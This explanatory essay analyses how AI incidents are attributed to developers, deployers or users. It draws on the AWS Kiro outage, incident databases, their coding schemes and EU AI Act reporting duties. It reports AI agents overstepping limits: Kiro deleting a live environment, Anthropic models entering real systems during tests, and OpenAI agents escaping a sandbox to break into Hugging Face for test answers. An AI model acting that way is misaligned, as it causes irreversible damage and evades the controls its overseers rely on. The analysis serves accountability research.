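# How AI incidents get attributed to the model or to the deployer

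## Developers, deployers and four meanings of "caused by"

In the study of artificial intelligence (AI) incidents, attribution means saying what or whom a harm was due to. An incident is an event in which the use, testing or failure of an AI system led to harm or nearly did. Most attributions name one of three parties. The developer trains a model and supplies it. The deployer is the organisation that puts an AI system to use under its own authority and chooses its task, its permissions and how closely anyone supervises it. The user gives the system its instructions, and may or may not work for the deployer. Journalists, regulators, judges and the companies themselves make attributions, and they often disagree about the same event.

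They disagreed sharply over a small outage at Amazon in December 2025.

### The Kiro outage

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing division, offers a tool called Cost Explorer that customers use to track their cloud spending. In mid-December it went down in part of mainland China. Two months later the Financial Times reported that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes to the system. A coding agent is a program in which a language model plans a task, writes code and runs commands on real machines. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that the interruption lasted 13 hours and that the agent had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment".

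The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* gives the rest of the newspaper's account, which is mostly about permissions. AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of their operator and gave them the same access. The engineers did not need a second person's approval for the change, although AWS would normally require it.

Amazon replied the next day that the interruption was "the result of user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", and that the same problem "could occur with any developer tool (AI powered or not) or manual action". It said the interruption had affected one service in one of 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted the company about it. Amazon said it had since added "numerous safeguards" and named one, mandatory peer review for production access, which roughly means that a colleague must approve before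 an engineer changes the live systems customers use. GeekWire's *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report blaming AI coding tools* points out that the original story already included the short version of this defence, "user error, not AI error".

The two sides contradict each other less than the headlines suggest. They disagree about a second outage, which the Financial Times placed at AWS and which a spokesperson later told GeekWire had happened elsewhere in Amazon. According to TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap*, Amazon neither confirmed nor denied the deletion. But Amazon itself said that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", and it made peer review mandatory afterwards, which implies that it hadn't been mandatory before. The remaining dispute is mostly about which of the agreed facts should be called the cause.

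### The layers of a deployed system

Incidents are hard to attribute partly because "the AI" refers to several things at once. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, published by Claude's developer Anthropic, divides an agent into the model, a harness of instructions and guardrails, the tools it can use and the environment it runs in. Anthropic says that most policy discussion centres on the model, but that behaviour depends on all four and a well-trained model can still do damage through an overly permissive tool. A model developer has an obvious interest in that argument, but the Kiro case supports it.

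For working out who did what, a slightly different division is more useful, because it follows the lines of control.

| Layer | What it is | Who usually controls it | In the Kiro outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained network that selects the next action | The developer | Amazon did not say which model was running |
| Harness | The software around the model that gives it prompts, tools, permissions and memory | Whoever builds the agent product | Amazon |
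| Permissions | The accounts, data and systems the agent can reach | The deployer | AWS, through a role broader than expected |
| Safeguards | Filters, monitors and approval steps added around the model | Product maker and deployer, each for its own | Kiro's confirmation prompts; no second approver |
| User instruction | The request | The user | An AWS engineer's; the wording is not public |
| Supervision | Someone watching who can step in | The deployer sets the rule, the user carries it out | Engineers reportedly let the agent work alone |

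One organisation can hold several of these layers. Anthropic uses its own agents in-house, which makes it developer and deployer together. Amazon built Kiro's harness, deployed Kiro and employed the user. It may well not have made the model: a release note of 12 December, Kiro's *Claude Opus 4.5 support for AWS IAM Identity Center users* (2025), has a picture of the menu from which users pick a model, and all four entries are Anthropic's. (European Union law says "provider" where this text says "developer", and the EU term also covers companies that build systems on someone else's model, so it would fit Amazon here.)

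That split is normal. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 prominent agent products, found that only the frontier AI companies and Chinese developers run their own models. Most of the others use GPT, Claude or Gemini models.

The safeguards row leaves open whether Kiro asked the engineer for approval. Amazon's defence included the claim that Kiro by default "requests authorization before taking any action". Yet in Kiro's *Autopilot*, a manual page for the desktop version dated 18 December 2025, Amazon described a default mode in which the agent can run commands "without asking for approval at each step". By August 2026, according to the manual's *Privacy and security* page, commands in every mode waited for approval unless the user had put them on a trusted list. The command-line version has a setting that turns off all the prompts. Amazon did not say which version or setting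 the engineer used, so the prompt may have been off by default, the engineer may have turned it off, or it may have appeared and the engineer clicked "yes". The product's designers bear some responsibility if it was off by default, while "user error" is a fairer description if the engineer turned it off or clicked "yes".

### Four questions

Even if every layer were known, "what caused it?" would still conflate four questions: what made a causal difference, who was at fault, who is legally liable, and who could best have prevented the harm.

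A factor made a causal difference if the outage would not have happened, or would have been less likely, without it. Nearly every layer of the Kiro case meets this test. With a narrower role, the agent could not have deleted the environment. A second reviewer would probably have refused the change. If the model had chosen a less destructive repair, the wide permissions would have done no harm that day. One factor being a cause does not rule out the others, and there are formal measures of how much each joint cause contributed.

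Amazon's best argument is that any tool or any person could have triggered the same failure. This shows that outages of this kind can happen without AI, but not that AI made no difference to this one. Any car can slide off an icy road, but the driver's speed may still be the reason that a particular car did. To support its description of the AI's presence as "a coincidence", Amazon would need to compare the AI tool with engineers who had the same role and the same problem, and show how often they would have torn down a live environment. The company told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence of mistakes being more common with AI tools, which is the right sort of claim, but it gave no figures.

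A person is at fault if they did worse than their job required, and they can help cause an incident without being at fault. The "user error" Amazon specified was in the access controls, and the engineer who ran Kiro may not have been at fault for it. The phrase "broader permissions than expected" leaves open whether the engineer knew how much access the role gave, and Amazon did not say who had configured the role. If the Financial Times's sources are right that tools inherited their operator's access and needed no second approval, this was a working practice, and managers answer for working practices. Kyler Middleton, a software engineer at the healthcare company Veradigm, told TechTarget that engineers should not generally be able to run commands in production, and that "AI or not", so much access should not come without peer review. The model has no job requirements, so it cannot be at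 fault in this sense, but the people who trained it or chose to ship it inside Kiro can be at fault for how it behaves.

Liability is about who must pay or answer under the law, and courts use their own tests of causation to decide it. The question may never have arisen over Cost Explorer, since no customers complained. If a customer had sued, the defendant would most likely have been AWS, because employers ordinarily answer for the mistakes their staff make at work. If the same thing happened at a bank that pays to use Kiro, Amazon would plainly want the bank to bear the loss. In Kiro's *Security considerations*, a manual page last updated a month before the outage, Amazon warned that a request to "optimize" a customer's rented servers might shut down running ones. It also told users, "You are responsible for all actions performed by Kiro." A line in a manual does not decide a lawsuit, but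 the likely payer would still differ between the two cases, even if the agent, the command and the missing reviewer were the same.

Who could best have prevented the outage depends on how much effort each safeguard takes and how widely it applies. The engineer could have watched the agent, but that would have used up much of the time the agent was meant to save. AWS's managers could require a second approval with one rule, and they did so after the outage. Kiro's product team could build a hard stop before any deletion of a live environment, which would also protect outside customers. The team has since taken a similar approach with its own systems. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an agent that investigates alarms for the group running Kiro's servers. Of the agent's tool calls, 96.9% only read data, and the team can require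 approval for the rest.

It is therefore defensible to say that the model's choice, the role's broad permissions and the missing reviewer all made a difference, that whoever ran access control was at fault, perhaps with the engineer, and that AWS would have been liable if anyone had had a claim. It is also defensible to say that AWS's managers were best placed to prevent this incident, and Kiro's designers to prevent the next one elsewhere. The description "user error, not AI error" doesn't fit any of these answers very well.

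Amazon's fix does not settle the argument either. The Decoder says the late arrival of peer review "sits uneasily" with a story of simple user error. That seems right, because a missing rule is an organisation's failure rather than one person's mistake. But peer review guards against bad deletions by humans as well as agents, so its adoption is not evidence about the model. Neither peer review nor staff training, the two measures Amazon named, would change what Kiro's model tends to do when it encounters a broken environment.

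### Many hands

The difficulty of assigning responsibility among many contributors predates AI. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named it "the problem of many hands" in a 1980 article on public officials. He argued that so many people contribute to a government decision that it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the result. One official might draft a policy, another approve it and a third carry it out. Thompson still wanted to judge each person by what that person had contributed, knew and could have done, and he objected to blaming whoever sits at the top or the organisation as a whole.

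Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, applied the idea to computing in "Accountability in a Computerized Society" (1996). Her central example was the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. Faulty software, the lack of hardware interlocks that would have caught the fault, and the manufacturer's slow response to early reports all contributed to the overdoses. Nissenbaum listed many hands as one of four barriers to accountability. Another was the habit of blaming the computer, which draws attention away from the people who built and ran it.

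AI agents make the problem worse in one respect, because the different companies that contribute to an agent often cannot see each other's work. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* gives the example of HubSpot, a software company whose Breeze product lets businesses build their own agents on OpenAI's models. HubSpot and the customer both shape the finished agent, but "neither fully controls or has visibility into the other's contribution". HubSpot cannot foresee every use, and the customer cannot inspect the model. Published documents provide little of the missing information. The Index found no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents. Kiro was an easy case by comparison, since Amazon owned nearly every layer and could inspect most of them, yet people still could not agree on what to call the cause.

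### The moral crumple zone

When many people contribute to a failure, sometimes nobody is blamed and sometimes one person takes all the blame. "Moral Crumple Zones" (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, describes how the second outcome happens. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that in a highly automated system, the nearest human operator can take the blame despite having had only limited control over what the system did, and that this protects the technology. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people aboard. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and pilots whose job had largely become monitoring had to fly a confusing aircraft by hand within seconds. Much of the public story was about pilot error.

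Nissenbaum worried that people would blame the computer to avoid responsibility, whereas Amazon's reply blamed a person. GeekWire notes that the company sells these tools to AWS customers, which makes a story about AI-caused outages especially unwelcome. Corey Quinn's *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* (2026) makes the crumple-zone complaint without using the term. It says Amazon lays off staff, pushes the remaining engineers to use AI, and then blames them for supervising it badly. Quinn is a consultant on AWS bills writing a scathing opinion column, but he also credits AWS with owning up to ordinary outages very well, and could not recall it ever demanding that a newspaper correct its coverage of one.

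The December outage fits Elish's pattern only in how it was labeled. Unlike a pilot with seconds to react, the engineers could have used Kiro's mode that pauses for review, but according to the Financial Times they chose to let the agent run. The remedy was also mainly to change AWS's procedures.

A second episode came in March 2026, after a run of outages on Amazon's shopping site. Amazon said that only one of them involved AI tools. In that case, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The company again blamed "user error", but this time added that its own systems had let the error spread further than it should have. According to Fortune (2026), an internal document prepared for a meeting had originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", and CNBC reported that someone deleted the reference before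 the meeting. The attribution therefore changed between the draft and the meeting, though the deletion may have corrected a mistake.

More engineers will probably end up in this position as agents take on more work. In its 2026 framework for AI agents, IMDA, Singapore's digital regulator, wrote that humans "must remain accountable" and that continuous oversight of everything agents do "becomes impractical at scale". Both statements are reasonable, but if the accountable human is whoever typed the request, that person will answer for actions nobody expected them to watch, which is the arrangement Elish described. Accountability should instead rest with the people who decided how much the agent could do unwatched. Amazon never said who those people were in the Kiro case.

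## How incident databases name developers and deployers

The Kiro outage was a single event that received an unusual amount of reporting. To find out who is behind AI incidents in general, researchers and policymakers use public databases that collect hundreds of them. The best known is the AI Incident Database. Its founder, Sean McGregor, took the idea from aviation, where investigators made flying much safer by archiving and studying past accidents. The database opened in November 2020 and held more than 1,200 incidents by October 2025 (Hoffmann, 2025, *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*). Its editors work almost entirely from news stories and other public documents, so they can record only as much about causes as those documents contain.

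### From news story to database entry

Anyone can submit a news story to the AI Incident Database by entering its address, author, date and full text in a web form. An editor then checks whether the database already covers the event. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) calls each source a "report" and each event an "incident", and one incident can have dozens of reports. If a robotaxi blocks an ambulance and a regulator looks into it months later, the regulator's notice goes under the original incident.

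Editors accept a new event only if it is specific, it led to harm or nearly did, and the AI made a difference. They apply a but-for test to the last condition, asking whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. If it would, they leave the story out. For each story that meets the conditions, an editor writes a title and a description of about 500 characters, then fills in fields for the alleged developer, the alleged deployer, the alleged harmed or nearly harmed parties, and the systems involved.

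One of the guide's sample titles concerns the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, whose emergency motion in a bankruptcy case contained AI-generated errors. The firm is the deployer, and the developer is whoever made the tool. Editors should not guess the developer from a company's business relationships, so if no source named the tool, the entry would name only the law firm.

Editors have to ask the but-for question only about the AI, not about factors such as an overly broad permission or a missing reviewer. Those factors appear in the entry only if the short description has room for them. The Kiro outage would be a borderline case under these rules, because ordinary downtime does not count without evidence of further harm. If an editor included it, Amazon would be listed as both developer and deployer, but the entry would have no field for AWS's access rules, which were the subject of the dispute.

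The database counts a near miss only if something outside the system prevented the harm. It includes cases where a worker cuts the power to a robot that is behaving dangerously, but usually excludes cases where the robot detects its own fault and shuts down. It therefore contains few cases in which built-in safeguards worked, which makes it a poor source for estimating how effective they are.

### What "alleged" covers

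The editors do not investigate incidents themselves. They use "alleged" to mark claims that come from the sources, and they change an entry's wording as the evidence changes. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to state a violation directly if a court or regulator has formally found one, but to keep calling the wrongdoing "alleged" if a company settles without admitting anything. They also warn that calling an AI system "implicated" does not mean that it was solely responsible, that its developer broke the law or that anyone has proved a defect.

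The developer field records who built, trained or supplied the AI, whether or not the AI did anything wrong. If a scammer clones someone's voice with a tool that worked as designed, the tool's maker is still listed as the developer. Developers whose products are widely used will tend to rank high by number of incidents, so the ranking alone is weak evidence of how safe those products are.

The deployer field covers anyone who selected, operated, authorised or intentionally used the system, including users and attackers. A hospital that supervised a diagnostic tool badly and a criminal who made a deepfake (a realistic fake image, recording or video) both count as deployers. The number of deployers therefore doesn't measure how many organisations failed to supervise an AI.

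The AIAAIC Repository, another large collection, defines developers differently. Its definitions, which *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) reprints, count a company as a developer if it adapts a general-purpose system for a specific purpose. A bank that turned a general model into a customer-service chatbot could be a developer there and a deployer in the AI Incident Database, even if the editors of both had read the same article.

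### Incidents with no known developer

Often no source identifies the developer. Older entries in the AI Incident Database use placeholders, such as one for unknown generative AI tools. Under the October 2026 guide, editors should no longer add "Unknown" tags routinely, but they can still enter a general class of developer if the sources support it. Anyone counting unknown developers over time will have to allow for this change.

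Published counts disagree on how many incidents have no known developer. The MIT AI Incident Tracker, a project that re-codes the database's incidents and publishes charts of the results, puts the share at almost half on an undated page, *Alleged Developers*. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) used a copy of the same database from 10 March 2025 and found that both the developer and the deployer were known in 71.5% of incidents, so at most 28.5% could have lacked a known developer. The two teams may have treated placeholders differently, or the tracker may have used a later copy with more deepfake scams, but neither team explains the gap.

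OpenAI and Meta are the developers named most often in the tracker, with 14% and 10%. These are shares of the incidents since 2015 that involved one of the ten most frequently named developers, so each company's share of all incidents must be smaller. OpenAI's numbers rose steeply in 2023, after it released ChatGPT in November 2022. A sudden gain of many millions of users would produce that rise even if the model was no more dangerous than its rivals.

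Missing names are also concentrated in deepfake incidents. Neither the developer nor the deployer was known in 9.4% of the incidents that Richards and colleagues studied, and 80% of those involved deepfakes. Hoffmann explains that outsiders generally cannot tell which model is inside a harmful system, so they often cannot tell whether somebody misused an ordinary model or built a tool to do harm. The user intended the harm in both cases, but the developer did only in the second. The database has the least information about developers in the cases where that information would settle whom to blame.

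### Schemes for coding causes

The basic entry records little about cause, so several groups have added coding schemes on top of it. These schemes differ mainly in whether a coder can record more than one cause.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, designed its harm taxonomy to sort harms rather than causes. Coders separate tangible harm, such as injury or financial loss, from intangible harm, such as a violation of rights. They also record whether the AI's behaviour can be linked to the harm, and the AI Incident Database lists the permitted answers as yes, no and maybe. "Maybe" is useful because many news stories leave the link unclear. Like the but-for test, this question covers only the AI.

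The Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy comes closest to a causal analysis. A coder records what the system was for, what techniques it used and which technical failures could explain the harm, then marks each answer as "known" or "potential". The coder also records the reasoning behind each answer and the passages that support it, so that a later editor can change "potential" to "known" or withdraw the answer. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reported that, of more than 750 incidents, 188 had codes in this scheme and 214 had codes in CSET's.

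The scheme can record several causes for one incident, but only technical ones. Paeth and colleagues acknowledge that this poorly suits incidents where the technology worked, such as a malicious deepfake. It would also miss much of the Kiro case. An annotator could enter the model's choice of a destructive repair as a potential failure, but would have nowhere to record AWS's missing second approval.

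The MIT causal taxonomy gives each incident one answer for the responsible entity (human, AI or other), one for intent (intentional, unintentional or other) and one for timing (before or after deployment). For Kiro, a coder who followed the Financial Times's version would record "AI, unintentional, post-deployment", while one who followed Amazon's would record "human, unintentional, post-deployment", so coding the incident would require taking a side in the dispute. "Human" would also cover the engineer, the managers who set the approval rules and the designers of Kiro, although distinguishing between them matters most for attribution.

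The fourth scheme belongs to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that runs a monitor of AI incidents in the news. Each entry has an AI-generated summary, an AI-generated explanation of why the event counts as an incident, and labels such as the industry, the type of harm and the task the AI was doing.

| Scheme | What it records about cause | Can it hold two causes? |
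|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database entry | Alleged developer and deployer; systems involved | Several names fit in a field, but not what each one contributed |
| CSET harm taxonomy | Whether the AI's behaviour is linked to the harm | No; it asks only about the AI |
| Goals, Methods and Failures | Technical failures, each known or potential | Yes, if both are technical |
| MIT causal taxonomy | Entity, intent and timing | No; one answer to each question |
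| OECD monitor | An explanation in ordinary prose | Only in the prose |

Hoffmann, of CSET, offers a more flexible list of six mechanisms. Three are intentional: harm by design, misuse, and attacks on AI systems. The other three are AI failures, failures of human oversight, and "integration harm", the unintended effects of putting a system into a particular setting. Several can operate in one incident, so the Kiro incident could be both an AI failure and a failure of oversight. Hoffmann tested the list on 200 randomly selected incidents. In unclear cases, Hoffmann assumed the harm was unintentional, because evidence of what developers and deployers intended is rarely public. This rule is sensible, but it means some incidents are labelled "unintentional" only because evidence is missing.

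The forced choices in the MIT scheme produce the figures that are easiest to quote. On its current, undated overview page, the MIT AI Incident Tracker classes about half of all incidents as intentional and only 2% as pre-deployment. The 2% mostly reflects when the public gets hurt, so it does not show that developers' work before release causes hardly any harm. A flaw from training usually hurts nobody outside the company until someone deploys the model, and problems that a company finds in its own tests seldom reach the newspapers.

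### Language models as coders

Coding by hand is slow, which is why CSET's scheme and the Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy each covered only about a quarter of the database in 2024. The MIT tracker covers all of it because a language model does the coding. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025), written by the tool's creator, describes an early version that called Anthropic's Claude Sonnet twice for each incident. The first call summarised the reports, listed the harms and assigned the causal codes. The second rated the severity of each harm using only the structured list of harms, because commentary in the original articles had led to misclassifications. The tool also stored a short justification for every decision so people could trace its mistakes.

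Mylius's spot-checks suggested that the severity rating was one or two points away from a human's in roughly 20% of incidents. This is not direct evidence about the causal codes, since choosing between "human" and "AI" is a different kind of judgement from rating a financial loss. Mylius described the work as a proof of concept and called its patterns "illustrative". The post also reports no test of whether Claude codes incidents involving its own developer differently from those involving competitors.

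The tracker has since moved to a pipeline run by the company Arcola AI. According to the current overview page, the pipeline agrees with the consensus of human experts about as well as two independent experts agree with each other. This is encouraging, but two experts may not agree very often, and the page gives no figure for either comparison. It says that an article is forthcoming. Paeth and colleagues found that clearer definitions and repeated revisions reduced the variation between CSET's human coders but did not remove it. The tracker's publishers advise readers to treat its patterns as indicative and to check them by other means.

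The OECD monitor's entry *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* is a recent example of automated attribution. It covers security tests between April and July 2026 in which Anthropic's models got into the real systems of three organisations. The entry's AI-generated explanation attributes the harm to the models' "malfunction (due to misconfiguration of test environments)", which places fault with both the models and whoever set up the tests. Both could have contributed, so in one way this is better than a forced choice. But the explanation does not name who misconfigured the environments, and none of the entry's labels distinguishes the models' malfunction from the faulty test setup. Someone who filtered the monitor by label would find a digital-security incident that affected businesses, with no mention of the misconfiguration.

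The entry also lists the AI's task as "event/anomaly detection", although the models had just broken into other people's systems. The mistake does little harm by itself, but it suggests that no one checked the labels closely. The OECD cautions that the monitor's content does not represent its official views.

### How named companies respond

Naming a company might prompt it to explain what happened. Richards and colleagues tested this with 962 incidents and the 4,743 reports attached to them. They sorted the incidents by who was harmed, whether the developer and deployer were known, and whether the two were the same organisation, as they were in almost 45% of cases. They then read all 638 reports on the 48 incidents for which the database's editors had tagged at least one "response", a public acknowledgement by a developer or deployer. Finally, they compared similar incidents with and without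 a response.

Only five of the 163 reports that carried the tag met its definition of an official, proactive statement from a developer or deployer. (The paper gives the total as 64 in one place, but 163 fits its statement that 97% did not meet the definition.) One of the five was Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a chatbot that began posting racist messages within a day of its release. Richards and colleagues judged that even these statements expressed an intention to learn but revealed almost nothing about what the company had learned. The AI Incident Database's editors sometimes make the same complaint. In one case, they credit Facebook with a detailed account of how it removed a network of fake accounts, but note that the company gave no details on preventing a repeat.

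Most of the other tagged reports recorded reactions from outsiders such as parents and legislators. Some recorded companies' comments to journalists or regulators, which often shifted blame to another party, such as a deployer or supplier. When a tool for predicting sepsis made far more errors in hospitals than its developer had advertised, a spokesperson for the developer pointed out that customers could tailor the model to their own practice. The publisher of Sports Illustrated, accused of running AI-generated articles under invented names, said an outside supplier had assured it that humans wrote them.

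The paper claims that having an identifiable responsible party does not make a response more likely. Incidents in which one organisation was both developer and deployer made up 45% of the database but only 33% of the incidents with responses. That is 16 incidents out of 48, only about six fewer than an even spread would give. Incidents with neither party known were three times as common among those with responses as in the database overall. This difference is too large to dismiss, but it comes from outsiders' reactions. Deepfake nudes of students at one New Jersey high school drew 21 tagged responses from parents, police, lawmakers and others. The pattern shows that people demand new laws when they have nobody to hold to account, not that unidentified developers and deployers are more likely to respond.

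Richards and colleagues found some responses from big technology companies to incidents involving their own chatbots, but none when another business had deployed their language model. They suggest that deployment through third parties may have reduced the pressure on developers to answer for harm. That is plausible, and the number of such incidents has probably grown since. Journalists may also have simply contacted the business whose name was on the product.

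### Two hundred and two incidents, usually one culprit

*Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* offers the most detailed breakdown of responsible parties. Two researchers coded 202 privacy and ethics incidents from 2023 and 2024, using the AIAAIC Repository's write-ups. Each week they independently coded the same batch of reports, then met to settle disagreements. Their scheme allowed several causes and several responsible parties per incident, so it is a good test of how coders assign responsibility when they don't have to pick just one.

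The study held AI developers and their partners responsible in 33% of incidents, malicious people in 25%, organisations that had adopted AI in 19%, government bodies that had adopted it in 10%, and the algorithm itself in 7%. It classified causes separately, attributing 58% of incidents to organisational causes, such as using people's data without proper consent, 34% to human causes and 12% to technical ones. Only 5% had a "developer cause", which the study defines as someone deliberately building in a harmful function. Someone could therefore quote the study honestly as showing either that developers cause 5% of incidents or that they are responsible for 33%.

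The coders also rarely named more than one party, though they were allowed to. The study's counts add up to 200 parties across the 184 incidents where any party was named, so at most 16 incidents had two or more. For causes, the counts add up to 278 across 187 incidents, or about 1.5 per incident. The coders therefore often identified several causes but held only one party responsible, perhaps because the repository's short write-ups tended to focus on one party.

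The percentages also don't represent AI incidents in general. The researchers selected entries that the repository had labelled as privacy or ethics issues, and complaints about data and consent are naturally directed at the companies that collected the data. When they checked 20 entries without those labels, 12 met their definitions. They found this reassuring because the 12 showed similar patterns, but it also means the labels had missed many relevant cases.

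### Publicity or cause

A serious objection to all of these figures is that they may reflect publicity more than causes, because journalists choose surprising or contentious stories and volunteers submit only a fraction of those. Hoffmann accepts that the database overrepresents attention-grabbing events and probably underrepresents integration harms, which tend to be dull. If so, the MIT tracker's finding that half of incidents are intentional is likely too high for AI harm as a whole, since a deepfake of a film star is more likely to be reported than a badly chosen scheduling tool.

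Richards and colleagues concede nearly all of this. They do not treat the database as an accurate picture of real incidents, and they refuse even to use the number of reports to measure press attention, because one prolific submitter told them of sometimes running out of time to search for articles. They argue instead that press coverage is good evidence about how companies, victims and lawmakers behave after an incident. By comparing similar cases, they can study that behaviour without claiming to know how common each kind of incident is.

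This works for the reactions they did find. It works less well for the missing ones, on which several of their conclusions depend, because a company may have made a statement that no volunteer submitted. It also does not justify the causal percentages. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* answers the objection by citing the size and diversity of its sample. That answer is even weaker, because a larger sample of what newspapers tend to cover has the same bias.

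Better selection would only partly help, because the articles lack the necessary facts. Turri and Dzombak (2022), in *Why We Need to Know More*, compared the fields of three incident databases and concluded that the databases described the observable features of incidents but largely missed the underlying factors. They argued that investigators may need to see a system's inputs and outputs, its training data and a log of later changes to find those factors. Paeth and colleagues add that some of this information may no longer exist even inside the company, for example because nobody kept adequate logs. They also think it will sometimes be impossible to determine whether the harm would have happened without the AI, since that is a question about events that never took place.

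Public sources can support a proper causal analysis when somebody with access has investigated first, but most AI incidents have no such investigation. Richards and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Carl Macrae of the first crash in which a self-driving vehicle killed a pedestrian. Macrae identified 24 sources of risk, from the technology to the organisation's structure and culture, but could do so only because official investigators had published their findings.

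The companies involved could often supply the missing information, and McGregor had hoped that they would. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) admits that after eight years this sharing has not happened on the scale intended, and blames the law more than indifference. A plaintiff's lawyer would most like to obtain a frank internal account of what went wrong, and a court can order a company to hand it over. The people who best understand a failure therefore have good reason not to write down its causes.

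## How mandatory incident reports ask about cause

Some governments now require companies to report certain AI incidents. A mandatory report can contain facts that journalists could not get, such as a system's logs or test results. But the company that writes it usually has a stake in who gets blamed. Most of these laws also require the company to say whether the AI was involved, but not what each party contributed to the incident.

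### Serious incidents under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 applies many of its requirements to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education or border control, or as safety parts of regulated products. Under Article 73, the provider of a high-risk system must report any serious incident to the authorities of the country where it happened. An incident is serious if it "directly or indirectly leads to" death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

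The provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or the "reasonable likelihood" of one. It has at most 15 days, or 10 if someone died and 2 if the incident disrupted critical infrastructure. It can send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate, and it must tell the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes.

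This test resembles the but-for test that editors of the AI Incident Database apply, but its threshold is lower and the provider, who is less neutral, applies it. The provider has to determine whether its system led to the harm, regardless of fault, so it can't avoid reporting by blaming the customer.

The European Commission published draft guidance on these terms in September 2025. In its example of an indirect link, a system analyses a medical image wrongly, and the link to the patient's harm holds even though the harm came from a doctor's decision based on that analysis. The draft also covers foreseeable misuse, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance For Serious AI Incidents* (2025), so a provider may have to report harm that a customer caused by ignoring the instructions. In *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*,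 the law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from August 2026, but the draft still appears to be the latest version.

Tech Policy Press' *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* criticises the draft for assuming "a simplistic one-on-one causality map" and overlooking harm that builds up through interactions between AI systems. This is only partly fair, since the word "indirectly" allows for cases where a doctor, a hospital and a piece of software all contributed. But if two companies' agents jointly harmed someone, each company would assess its own system and file its own report, and both might miss that the interaction was the cause.

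### When the deployer has to report

Deployers have a smaller role. Under Article 26, a deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. If it can't reach the provider, it takes over the provider's reporting duties. It must also keep whatever logs it controls for at least six months. The authorities can hear from both the provider and the deployer, but normally only the provider has to investigate.

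Under Article 25, a deployer becomes a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. For example, if a firm sets up a general-purpose chatbot to rank job applicants, the firm becomes the provider of a high-risk system and must report its incidents, while the chatbot's maker no longer counts as a provider of that system. The firm knows what instructions it wrote and how its recruiters use the rankings, but it has little idea why the model ranks one applicant above another.

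The European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment from July 2026, is meant to close this gap. It requires the original provider to tell the new one about known limitations and failure modes, and to give it technical access for testing. The original provider is exempt if it has clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one, so companies that sell general-purpose tools have an obvious reason to specify this.

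### What applies in December 2026

Most of these duties do not apply yet. The Omnibus postponed Articles 25 and 26, along with the rules on which systems count as high-risk. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems such as hiring tools, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

The Omnibus did not postpone Article 73, which has formally applied since 2 August 2026. The law firm Steptoe notes in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* that duties the Omnibus does not specifically address keep their existing dates. Article 73 now requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, although the rules that define "high-risk" do not apply yet.

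The duty probably doesn't apply to any system at the moment. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that, under the grace period, a type of high-risk system that reaches the market before the new dates is exempt until its design changes significantly. That would include every high-risk system now on sale, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

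Once the duties start, the developer's and the deployer's accounts of the same incident may go to different regulators. A developer that builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model will usually report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models. National authorities will still supervise its customers. The AI Office must pass the developer's report on to the country where the developer or its legal representative is based, which may not be the country where the harm occurred.

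### The duty for the most capable models

Article 55 already imposes a separate duty on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. They must track and document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay". The duty took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to impose fines a year later.

Most large developers have signed a voluntary code of practice that spells out how to comply. Tech Policy Press' *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* names Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories and says that Meta declined. Signatories agree to report far more about causes than Article 55 specifies, including the chain of events that led directly or indirectly to the harm and a root-cause analysis that covers the model's outputs, the inputs behind them,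 and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. A thorough developer could describe a customer's set-up under these headings, but the code does not specifically require it to say what permissions the customer gave the model or who was supervising it.

The best-known test of this duty came in July 2026, when OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability in a sandbox, a computing environment cut off from the internet. Agents running on two models escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get the answers to the hacking test. OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking activity (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*).

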